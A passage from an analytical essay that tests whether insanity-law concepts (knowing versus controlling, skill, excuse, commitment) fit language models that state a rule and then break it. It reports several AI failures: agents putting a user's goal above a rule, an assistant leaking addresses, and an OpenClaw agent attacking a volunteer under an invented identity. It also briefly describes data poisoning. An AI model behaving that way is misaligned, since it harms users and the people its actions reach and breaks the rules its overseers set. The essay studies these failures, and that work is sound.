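Even for people, losing the sense of being an action's author is very different from not being its author. A driver on a familiar road may have no sense of steering, but he is still to blame if he runs a red light. Garvey replies that such drivers regain their sense of agency as soon as something interrupts them, while a patient with an anarchic hand cannot regain it over the hand by paying attention. This difference is real, but it suggests that the patient has an excuse because he cannot take back control, which is the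 idea Garvey wanted to do without.

### Receptivity and reactivity

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza divided the capacity to respond to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. They hold people responsible for acts that result from a "mechanism", meaning a process such as deliberation or habit, that is their own and moderately reasons-responsive.

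Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity than reactivity. The mechanism must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but it need only react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any, which is doubtful. A man with an overwhelming fear of lifts might take one to escape a fire even if he could not take one to a job interview. The imaginary gallows has the same weakness, since someone who would stop in front of it may be unable to stop without it.

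Brink and Nelkin adapt this account to criminal law. They assess the capacities of the whole person, and they give equal weight to the cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and the volitional capacity to conform to that knowledge. Together these make up what they call normative competence. They begin with two extremes:

- A person is strongly responsive if, whenever there is sufficient reason to act, she recognises it and acts on it.
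- A person is weakly responsive if she does so in at least one situation.

Neither strong nor weak responsiveness to reasons can be the standard for blame. If only strongly responsive people were responsible, every wrongdoer would have an excuse, because the wrong itself would prove that she was not strongly responsive. If weak responsiveness were enough, a seriously ill man would be fully responsible as long as one extraordinary threat could have stopped him. The capacity that matters lies between the two and depends on how well a person's judgments and choices would follow her reasons across many situations.

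Brink and Nelkin also stress that responsibility depends on having these capacities, whether or not one uses them. A weak-willed man who could have kept his promise has no excuse for breaking it. Their reason is that blame presupposes a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which also explains why coercion can excuse a fully competent person. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023), a critique of Brink's later book on the subject, questions whether fair opportunity adds anything to the specific requirements it is supposed to unify. This may not matter for the insanity tests, because the two capacities already correspond to the two prongs.

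A person can have much more of one capacity than of the other because different things damage them. False beliefs and missing concepts limit what someone recognises, while fear, habit and competing desires limit what she does about it. The mother in Cardozo's example does what she believes is right even though it requires a terrible sacrifice, but a delusion has corrupted her sense of what is right. Keal, by contrast, recognised the wrong but could not act on that recognition, if his counsel was correct.

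The two capacities are linked, though. A person cannot act on a reason she has not recognised, so poor receptivity limits which reasons she can act on, even if her reactivity is perfect.

### Two models with the same success rate

Simple arithmetic shows what is lost by treating the capacity as one quantity. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Take the shop's rule against putting home addresses in emails, and suppose that a model follows it only by stating the rule when asked, recognising that it forbids the reply at hand, and leaving the address out. ("Recognising" here includes judging that no exception applies.) Then:

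> P(follows the rule) = P(states) × P(recognises, given that it states) × P(acts, given that it recognises)

Model A states the rule 98% of the time, recognises 95% of the cases it covers, and acts on 75% of those it recognises. Its success rate is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.70. Model B also states the rule 98% of the time, but it recognises only 75% of the cases and acts on 95% of those. Its success rate is 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.95, which is also about 0.70. Over 1,000 occasions, they would do as follows:

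| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot state the rule | 20 | 20 |
| States it but does not recognise the case | 49 | 245 |
| Recognises the case but sends the address | 233 | 37 |
| Follows the rule | 698 | 698 |

The models look equally good if we count only leaked addresses, but they tend to fail for different reasons. In about three quarters of its failures, Model A recognises the rule but doesn't act on it, while in about four fifths of its failures, Model B doesn't recognise the rule. A filter that flagged every address, raising recognition to 100%, would therefore lift Model B's success rate to 93% but Model A's only to about 74%.

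The difference could also decide a legal case. If the weaker figure in each model were 0.05 instead of 0.75, both would follow the rule about 5% of the time. Two people with the same failings, caused by mental disease, would both have an argument under the Model Penal Code, which excuses a lack of either capacity. Under the federal Act of 1984, which has no volitional prong, only the person who resembled Model B would have an argument. So a single score for responsiveness to reasons cannot replace the two prongs, even if both belong to one capacity.

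The formula leaves out compliance by luck. A model may omit an address it never noticed because the reply didn't call for one. If this happened in half of the cases that each model failed to recognise, Model A would comply 723 times in 1,000 and Model B 821 times, so the two would no longer tie. Someone who saw only the results might then conclude that Model B understood the rule better, even though it recognised fewer cases.

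More seriously, an excuse depends on what the models are able to do, and these figures measure only what they do. Model A's 0.75 could come from a lack of ability or a lack of motivation.

### How much capacity is substantial

Because the Model Penal Code requires only a lack of "substantial" capacity, a person who can occasionally act on a rule may still have an excuse. The jury has to decide how much capacity counts as substantial.

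The official commentary, as quoted by Garvey, defines substantial capacity as capacity "of some appreciable magnitude when measured by the standard of humanity in general". It contrasts this with severe illness that leaves only trivial traces of the capacity. By that rough standard, a person who acted on three quarters of the rules he recognised would probably not qualify, but a person who acted on one in twenty might.

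An average can mislead, because the legal tests concern the defendant's capacity at the time of the act. Model A might act on the rule with every patient customer and never with an angry one. If a quarter of the customers were angry, it would score 0.75 overall but zero with angry customers. Thrashing, an extreme example, was very rare across Opus 4.6's training, but in the triangle problem the model kept returning to 48.

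No psychiatric finding could settle where a court should draw the line. Even if we could measure a defendant's self-control perfectly, we would still have to decide how much effort other people may fairly demand of him, which is a moral question. Morse agrees on this point, since he regards how much irrationality an excuse requires as a moral and legal question. The law gives such questions to jurors because they speak for the community that would blame the defendant.

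The Durham rule did not define "mental disease or defect". According to Garvey, this left each side's experts to testify about whether the accused had one, and jurors could do little more than decide which experts to believe. In 1953 a majority of Britain's Royal Commission on Capital Punishment made a proposal that would have given jurors even more freedom than the Model Penal Code does. It recommended abolishing the M'Naghten test and letting jurors decide whether the accused was so disordered "that he ought not to be held responsible". Garvey sees some merit in vagueness, since a rule is worth having only if it sorts the sane from the insane more reliably than intuition does. But under a vague test, two juries can hear the same evidence and draw the line in different places.

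The exact wording of the test may matter less than lawyers assume. Garvey cites research in which jurors tended to reach the same verdict whichever test they were told to apply. A study of California found that the state's 1982 change from the Model Penal Code's test to M'Naghten did not affect how often defendants used the defence. These findings would be expected if jurors always judge a single general capacity, whatever the judge tells them about its parts, but also if they ignore the instructions and go by how ill the defendant seems.

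Jurors can compare a defendant with themselves and with other people they know, but it is much less clear what to compare a language model with. A model that withheld addresses 70% of the time would look severely impaired next to careful clerks who withheld them 99% of the time, but normal next to overworked clerks who managed 72%. Comparing it with other models would give a third answer, which would change with each new release.

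## The view that the model lacks a skill

On one view, many language models that state a rule and then break it lack the skill to follow it. Similarly, someone can know exactly how juggling works, badly want to keep three balls in the air, and still drop them because she lacks the skill. She understands what she is doing, and no rival desire makes her let go. If this view is right, neither prong of the insanity tests describes the models' failure.

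The Model Penal Code does not cover the juggler, even though she is unable to "conform", because it excuses incapacity only when it results from mental disease or defect, and clumsiness is neither. Other areas of law deal with lack of skill, sometimes harshly. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a civil case about a driving lesson that ended in a crash, the English Court of Appeal held the learner to the standard of a competent driver.

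### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. He was arguing against the idea that every intelligent act consists of considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing it well meant first considering another rule, considering that one well would require a third, and nobody would get started. At some point a person must be able to act without first considering a rule, and learning more rules will not supply that ability.

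The skill view differs from the cognitive view even if know-how is a kind of knowledge. In their 2001 paper *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that a cyclist knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and that she grasps this practically, which someone who has only read about cycling does not. If they are right, a model that cannot carry out a rule lacks some knowledge, and the skill view may seem to be a version of the cognitive view. But the cognitive prong covers only knowledge of what the act was and whether it was wrong, not knowledge of how to do the right thing instead.

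In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) applies Ryle's distinction to language models. He tested them on adjusting a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, and on choosing the settings for training a machine-learning model. In the task where the causes of success were easier to observe, the models' explanations succeeded 30 percentage points more often than their actions. In the other task, their actions succeeded 31 points more often than their explanations. The difference between the two gaps was 61 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91.

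A model that diagnoses a problem correctly but fails to fix it looks like someone who has factual knowledge but lacks know-how. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who can identify a disease but doesn't know a treatment for it may lack further facts about treatments rather than a skill.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A better test of skill is to give the model the whole procedure, so that it only has to carry it out. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. She may move only one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

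The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. Claude was nearly perfect with five discs. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy fell to about zero with larger stacks. The prompt stated the rule against putting a larger disc on a smaller one, so none of the models lacked it.

Shojaee and colleagues then added a correct algorithm to the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same number of discs. The same happened in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. This is good evidence for the skill view, since nothing in the task pushes a model toward misplacing a disc.

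The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The prompt allowed but did not require the model to use the algorithm as a scratchpad. The Checker Jumping algorithm also still involves searching for a solution by trying moves and backtracking from dead ends, so only the Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can carry out prescribed steps.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, raised other objections, including one about a third puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people had to cross a river in a small boat. The versions with six or more pairs had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those versions, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

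Lawsen also argued that the lists of moves were too long, because models can write only a limited amount. One model stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so to avoid making the answer too long. If that were the usual cause, the failure would be motivational, since the model would have been able to continue. But Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit, which he puts at 12 or 13 discs. They also tended to make their first wrong move early, at around the 40th or 50th of 255 moves in the eight-disc puzzle. Trying to keep the answer short could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

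Another possible cause is chance errors, which become more likely as the answer gets longer. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 without random token selection. It solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% with random selection. So the random selection did not cause the failures, though the model could still have made errors in its own computation.

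### Adding numbers over many turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that models fail at long puzzles because they make mistakes executing a plan they already have. To test execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total.

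The first tests covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Small errors add up quickly over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The number of steps H at which this chance falls to one half is then

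> H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A model that seems almost perfect on single steps can therefore still fail a long task almost every time.

The models did worse than a constant error rate would imply, because their accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by editing the record of earlier turns. When they inserted more wrong totals, the model made more mistakes at turn 100, even though they counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new number to the previous total, even a wrong one. They call this effect self-conditioning. It complicates the claim that nothing pulls the model away from the rule, since earlier errors seem to make later ones more likely. But it cannot explain the first error, which occurs when the record is still correct.

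When tested on each part of the task separately, the models could look up numbers and add two numbers almost perfectly over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total without looking anything up, and faster when they also had to look numbers up. They lacked the ability to keep track of a changing total while doing something else.

A defender of the cognitive view could cite this result as support. A model that has lost track of the discs may put a large one on a small one while its computation treats the peg as empty. It would then be mistaken about what it was doing, like the man with the loaf of bread. That may describe the individual move fairly, but it doesn't make the failure resemble insanity. Losing track of the discs, like losing count in a long sum, seems closer to the absent-mindedness in *R v Clarke*, which was not a defect of reason, than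 to a delusion.

Reasoning models do far better on this task. In versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six without writing out its working, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

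There seem to be no published results on this task for models released in 2026, which would probably do better still. The improvement up to GPT-5 suggests that the models of early 2025 lacked a skill that training and time to reason can largely supply. It also means that if a current model fails to apply a short, simple rule, there must be some other explanation, unless the rule is part of a much harder task.

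### Letting a program carry out the steps

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those that had failed in the Apple study, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs by writing a short program that would print the moves. He reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens at his estimate of ten per move, whereas the models finished their programs in under 5,000. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that a model can get with one tool call a result that it could not feasibly write out within a limited number of tokens.

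The computer that runs such a program contributes reliable execution but no knowledge of the puzzle, so if the model fails alone but succeeds with the computer's help, it lacked reliable execution. A correct program is also better evidence of knowledge than a correct definition, such as those the models gave in the Potemkin study. A human reader may fill the gaps in a vague definition, but a computer does exactly what the program specifies, and one wrong instruction usually ruins the result.

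Shojaee and colleagues object that solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the models' training data, so a model could write a correct program without understanding it. This worry is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise for programming students. One could test it by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, for example, or by inventing a new puzzle. If the model still wrote a correct program, it probably would not be reciting one from memory. Memory may also inflate the models' scores when they work alone. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points out that a model asked for the whole list of moves at once may be recalling it.

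A model's success with a program counts against the cognitive view, but it doesn't show that the model lacked a skill, because a program would also have corrected a failure caused by a pull toward a wrong answer. If software had computed the area in the triangle problem and filled in the answer box, it would have printed 24, however strongly Claude Opus 4.6 tended to write 48. Another test is needed to distinguish a missing skill from a pull.

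### Repeated errors and scattered errors

One way to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is pulled towards a particular answer is to run the same task many times and look at the pattern of errors. A model that lacks the skill should make many different mistakes, while a pull towards one answer should produce the same mistake repeatedly.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide a way to measure the pattern. They split a model's error into two parts:

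> error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is zero if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and one if its errors average to zero. The invented figures below show the calculation for ten fresh attempts at the triangle problem, where the correct area is 24.

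| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 every time | 576 | 0 | 0% |
| 18, 20, 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 26, 28, 30 | 0 | 11.4 | 100% |
| 24 five times and 48 five times | 144 | 144 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues used related measures suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions taking longer did not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question also had a larger share of error from variance, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones.

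Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions its share tended to rise, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance as the kind of unpredictable behaviour that causes industrial accidents. They don't equate variance with a lack of skill, but the comparison is natural. If it holds, their results suggest that lack of skill accounts for more of the error as tasks get longer. However, they chose tasks with clear right answers and think the training goals were sound. They expect bias to matter more where training rewards the wrong thing, as the faulty label did in the triangle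 problem.

The variance share can mislead when a pull succeeds only sometimes. In the last row of the table, half of the error comes from variance, yet every wrong answer is 48, so it is better to look at the wrong answers themselves. Each attempt should also start fresh, because a model that can see its earlier mistakes may repeat them (self-conditioning).

A repeated error may also come from a mistaken rule, such as the student's wrong pattern for a haiku, without any pull. Asking the model to write a program helps identify this case. A model with a mistaken rule should write the mistake into the program, while a model that only lacks the skill to execute the rule, or that a pull diverts, should write a correct one.

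Lack of skill may not always produce scattered errors. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn of the adding task several times and took the most common total, which improved its accuracy only slightly. If the right total had usually been the most common answer and the mistakes had been scattered, voting should have helped much more. Perhaps some hard sums lead the model to the same wrong total repeatedly, even though nobody gave it a reason to prefer that total.

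Counting repeated errors is useless for a rule that a model can break in only one way. The shop's assistant either includes the customer's address or leaves it out, so all of its violations look the same, whatever caused them.

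## The view that incapacity excuses do not fit machines

An insanity verdict spares a person blame that he would otherwise deserve. Nobody was going to blame Claude Opus 4.6 in that way for writing 48, so it needed no excuse. On this view, comparing language models with insane defendants is a mistake, even if a model's transcript resembles a patient's speech. Someone who holds this view can accept all the evidence about thrashing and broken rules and deny only that a legal excuse is a useful way to describe it.

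### What an excuse takes for granted

A driver who has a heart attack without warning and hits a pedestrian has an excuse. He is answerable for his driving in general, but not for this collision. A branch that falls on a pedestrian neither has nor needs an excuse, because branches are never answerable for anything. If a language model is like the branch, asking which incapacity excuses it is pointless.

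Insanity differs somewhat from the driver's excuse, though. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we tend to stop resenting someone who is deeply deranged and start thinking about how to manage or treat him, which is closer to how people deal with a faulty machine. But unlike any model so far, an insane defendant belongs to a group whose members are normally held responsible for what they do, and he has to persuade a court to exempt him.

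In her doctoral dissertation, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini asks whether an AI system could plead insanity. She answers that it could not if AI systems lack criminal capacity, the basic ability to understand and control one's conduct that the law requires of offenders. Her reason is that an insane offender once had certain qualities, which a disease then damaged. She also mentions a possible objection to any scheme that handles machines only through exceptions such as insanity and infancy, which is that the scheme would have no normal case to make exceptions from.

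Her reason claims more than the law supports. In *Parsons*, one of the two defendants, a daughter, had a severe intellectual disability, possibly from birth, and the Model Penal Code refers to a mental "defect" as well as a disease. A defendant can therefore count as lacking a capacity she never had. But a court can say she lacks it only because it knows what other people can do.

The same knowledge supports the presumption of sanity. Almost every adult who can state the rule against theft can also refrain from stealing, so it is fair to make a defendant who claims to be an exception prove it. The presumption matters most when the evidence is unclear, as when the psychiatrists disagreed about Keal. There is no such default for a model. The Potemkin study gives some reason to doubt that a model that states a rule can also apply it, but a court would have no better grounds for presuming incapacity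 than for presuming capacity.

Test results could support a much narrower presumption. If one version of the shop's assistant had left the address out in 990 of 1,000 varied trials, it would be reasonable to presume that it could do so again, until someone showed otherwise. The presumption would apply only to that version on similar tasks, and the developer would have to establish it again for each release.

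### Disease without a standard of health

The phrase "mental disease or defect" is harder to apply to machines. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), argued roughly that a part of an organism is diseased when it contributes less to survival and reproduction than that part normally does in the species. Other accounts give more weight to harm or to social values, but they also require some standard that the patient falls short of.

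A model could fall short of what its training normally produces or of what its developer wanted, and these standards conflict in the triangle problem. Training reinforced 48 just as it reinforces any answer that matches the stored label, so the association with 48 is not a defect by the first standard. It is a defect by the second because Anthropic wanted correct answers and the label was wrong.

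The second standard seems better, since anyone can check that the label is wrong. But it makes a model's health depend on someone else's wishes. If a shop wanted an assistant that frightened elderly customers into buying insurance, an assistant that didn't frighten them would count as sick. Ordinary rule-breaking is even harder to classify. Perhaps the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* put the user's goal above the rule because training had rewarded finished tasks. If so, there may be no single error to call a disease, and the tendency looks more like bad character, which no insanity test excuses.

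Assuming that AI systems could have criminal capacity, Giannini considers some clearer candidates for an insanity defence, including computer viruses and data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false examples in the training data so that a model learns, for example, to label any picture containing a small white box as a dog. Giannini thinks one could conceivably argue for the defence if a virus made a factory robot mistake a worker's head for a component and crush it.

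When a virus is involved, the system can at least be compared with a clean copy. Under English law, however, the virus might not count as a disease of the mind, because it is an external cause. It is also unclear how to tell external causes from internal ones in a model, since everything it learned, including how to multiply, came from outside.

### Whether a machine could be guilty in the first place

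The view would be much weaker if machines could commit crimes, since a defendant who can be guilty may need a defence. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) proposed three models of liability, one of which holds the AI system itself directly liable. Abbott and Sarch (2019) report in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that he sees no reason to exempt a machine from criminal liability if it meets every mental and physical element of an offence. An insanity plea would then at least be possible, but *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* only raises the question of such a plea and does not show that it would succeed.

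Persaud (2019), in *Protecting Against Ultron*, offers a test for the guilt of "deep learning machines" that makes no allowance for incapacity. An investigator reads the machine's source code to learn what its programmers told it to do, then judges how far its actions departed from those instructions. Persaud applies the test to a shopping program that two artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online black market, where it bought ecstasy pills. If the artists had programmed it to buy illegal goods, it was only following its instructions. If they had not, Persaud would find both a guilty act and a guilty mind.

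Persaud's test gives almost the opposite of the right result for a malfunctioning machine. Corrupted memory can make a program depart wildly from its instructions, and under the test the size of that departure would count as evidence of independent decision-making. Under an insanity test, a court at least considers whether the defendant could have known or done better. Reading source code would also reveal little about how a language model handles home addresses, for example, because no line of the code mentions them and the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set by training.

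Abbott and Sarch use the insanity defence as evidence of what criminal law requires. They point out that the law has defences such as infancy and insanity because punishment presupposes a capacity for culpable conduct. An entity without that capacity cannot properly be punished. This argument concerns whom the state may punish and does not imply that any AI system is insane.

They also sketch how the law could treat a machine as culpable anyway. On the theory they adopt, people are criminally culpable when their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. A system programmed to take account of human interests and legal requirements might therefore count as culpable if it then acted inconsistently with them. The shop's assistant, which can state the address rule but sends the address, nearly fits this description.

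Under Abbott and Sarch's scheme, illegal conduct counts as showing insufficient regard unless the defendant has an affirmative defence, and insanity is usually one. A legislature that adopted it would therefore need a way to distinguish models that disregarded a rule from models that could not follow it. The two prongs would be an obvious starting point, so the objection that excuses do not fit machines depends partly on what lawmakers decide. Abbott and Sarch advise against punishing AI. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks.

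Recent work mostly takes their advice for granted. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025) find that AI systems are legal objects, like cars and pet dogs, wherever the law has ruled, but they argue that some future systems may not fit that category. Mukherjee and Chang (*Operational Agency*, 2026) write that modern AI lacks consciousness and culpability, and that current law treats it as property. Neither argument relies on insanity. A lack of legal personhood covers everything a model does, so it applies to a correct 24 as much as to a mistaken 48.

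### Infancy, automatism and defective products

If insanity is the wrong comparison, infancy may be a better one, and Giannini prefers it. In Italy and Germany a child under 14 has no criminal capacity, however well she understands what she did. The infancy defense requires neither a disease nor an earlier period of health, so it avoids two of the difficulties above. The case also often moves to another branch of law, such as family law, and any adult accomplice can still be punished.

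The comparison with children is weaker when it comes to the adults responsible. Giannini quotes work by Mihailis Diamantis and colleagues, who point out that a child usually has one or two obvious people who might answer for her, while large and scattered teams build an algorithm. A fixed age limit also doesn't help explain the failure, because it treats a child who didn't know that matches start fires the same as one who knew and lit one anyway. Some American states allow a prosecutor to prove that a young child knew her act was wrong, but that requires the same inquiry as the cognitive prong.

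Automatism, the plea that the defendant's body moved without his will, has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. Abbott and Sarch note that if only movements guided by conscious mental representations count as voluntary, it is unclear how anything an AI system does could qualify. A legislature could avoid this problem by imposing duties on AI systems and treating a breach as an omission. Without such a change, a model would be an automaton whether it followed the address rule or broke it.

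The English law of automatism is nevertheless useful here. A defendant who acted as an automaton goes free if the condition had an external cause, but receives an insanity verdict if it came from a disease of the mind. In *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961), Lord Denning suggested that a mental disorder counts as such a disease if it has led to violence and is prone to recur. His criterion is too broad for a medical definition, and later courts have not treated it as the whole test. But it reflects one purpose of the disease requirement, which is to identify people who may do the same thing again. Asking whether a model's failure is prone to recur requires no theory of what a healthy model would be.

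The third alternative, a defective product, is closest to current law. Alexander and colleagues explain that when an object does harm, the law normally traces the harm to a person, for example through product liability. American lawsuits sometimes name an object as the defendant, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but such a suit only lets the court decide who may keep the object.

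Courts have already dealt with deadly machines in this way. Giannini describes how a robot on an assembly line in a Michigan car-parts factory crushed the head of Wanda Holbrook, a technician. A federal court held that the software running the line was a product under Michigan law, and it dismissed her husband's separate claim for ordinary negligence. The court did not have to decide whether the robot mistook her for a trailer part. In an earlier case, *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation* (1997), a robot killed a factory worker, and the court found for the manufacturer because the design was not defective. Persaud objects that the court never considered the robot's own liability, but it is hard to see what the worker's family would have gained if it had.

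Product law offers a substitute for the concept of health. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. The wrong label in the triangle problem resembles the first, and a training scheme that rewards finishing tasks over obeying rules resembles the second. These categories fit machines better than "disease of the mind" does, but they were made for products that do not state rules. To find out why a model stated a rule and then broke it, an engineer still has to ask whether the model recognised that the rule applied and whether that recognition had any effect.

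### What an insanity verdict does

The objection is based on the idea that an excuse ends the case. Many excuses do, but a defendant found not guilty by reason of insanity usually goes to a hospital. John Hinckley, whose acquittal led to the reforms of the 1980s, lived in a psychiatric hospital until 2016.

The leading American case is *Jones v. United States* (1983). Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and committed him to a hospital. After more than a year there, he argued that the authorities had to release him or begin ordinary civil commitment proceedings, in which they would bear the burden of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The verdict had established that he committed a crime because of mental illness, and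 the majority thought it reasonable to infer that he was still ill and dangerous. The government could hold him until he recovered or was no longer dangerous, even if that took longer than the maximum sentence, because he was not in hospital as a punishment.

Commitment therefore concerns what the person may do next, and it carries over to machines more easily than blame does. Giannini, quoting the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, points out that recalling a product or revoking a licence, which are measures akin to confinement, does not require treating an AI system as a person.

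The inference in *Jones* is arguably more reliable for a model than it was for Jones. A person may recover without treatment in the months between the act and the trial, and the dissenters doubted that one attempted theft showed much about Jones's future conduct. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same unless someone changes them, and every copy has the same weights. If a version has sent out a customer's address once, it will probably do so again in similar conditions. The future risk depends more on how often those conditions arise than on how serious the first leak was.

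A defender of the analogy can argue that the two prongs help an engineer sort failures and choose a response, even if nobody is to blame. If an assistant fails to detect addresses, a filter can flag them, but if it detects them and sends them anyway, the developer may have to retrain the model or install software that blocks the message. If a model keeps favouring one answer, as in the triangle problem, the engineer needs to correct the label or suppress the association. A reminder of the rule would not help there, because the model had already restated it several times.

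The opponent may answer, largely correctly, that this is ordinary fault diagnosis and owes nothing to insanity law. A mechanic also distinguishes a broken fuel gauge from a broken brake, without asking whether the car could tell right from wrong. The law adds long experience with people who have a defect but can talk, and whose correct statements mislead others about what they can do. The asylum doctors learned not to infer control from a patient's knowledge of right and wrong, and the drafters of the Model Penal Code learned not to infer much from a person's ability to recite a rule. Those lessons do not depend on blame, although the requirement of disease probably does.

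### Developers who plead their model's incapacity

A practical objection to the analogy is that a company might seem less responsible for what its model did if it could say the model had something like an irresistible impulse. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a model's autonomy can be used to avoid responsibility in this way. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

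The law of excuses does not support the company's argument, because an excuse protects only the person who has it. If a woman persuades a delusional man to burn down her neighbour's house, she is guilty of arson even if a jury acquits him. Lawyers call him an innocent agent. The first of Hallevy's three models, perpetration via another, applies this idea to people who commit crimes through machines. Likewise, the German rule that protects children under 14 leaves their accomplices liable.

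Most developers do not intend the harm, so the more relevant charge is carelessness, which a plea of incapacity may help prove. A company that says its model cannot reliably avoid sending out addresses has admitted to a danger. If the company knew this before it gave the model access to customers' records, the harm was foreseeable. Similarly, the common law has long held dog owners strictly liable for a bite if they knew the dog was vicious.

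Mukherjee and Chang would make this kind of reasoning systematic. They propose that courts examine how a system pursues goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has, and use the findings as evidence about the intentions, foresight and care of the people behind it. If a court found that a model lacked control, it would then have a reason to look more closely at the developer. A defendant would probably argue instead that the failure was too rare for anyone to foresee. The rarity of thrashing might support that argument, although Anthropic's published reports of thrashing also show that the company knew about it.

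These arguments assume that someone can be held responsible. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make this impossible, and that some organisations benefit from keeping it that way. From published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project after he rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. A rule requiring operators to register their agents would have helped the volunteer more than any ruling on whether the agent could have stopped.

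## What counts as knowing a rule

Supporters of the cognitive and volitional views can agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it knew the rule. They disagree partly about what "know" means, a question that has caused similar trouble in criminal courts.

In June 2001 Andrea Yates drowned her five children at her Texas home, under the delusion that Satan would torment them for eternity if they lived. Morse and Hoffman (2007), in *The Uneasy Entente Between Insanity and Mens Rea*, use her case to show that "know" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, knowing something only means being aware of it. Yates was aware that she was drowning children, that they would die, and that the law and ordinary morality forbade it, so she knew she was doing wrong. On the broad reading, knowing also requires enough understanding to guide one's conduct. Yates lacked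 that understanding because her delusion made the killings seem like a rescue.

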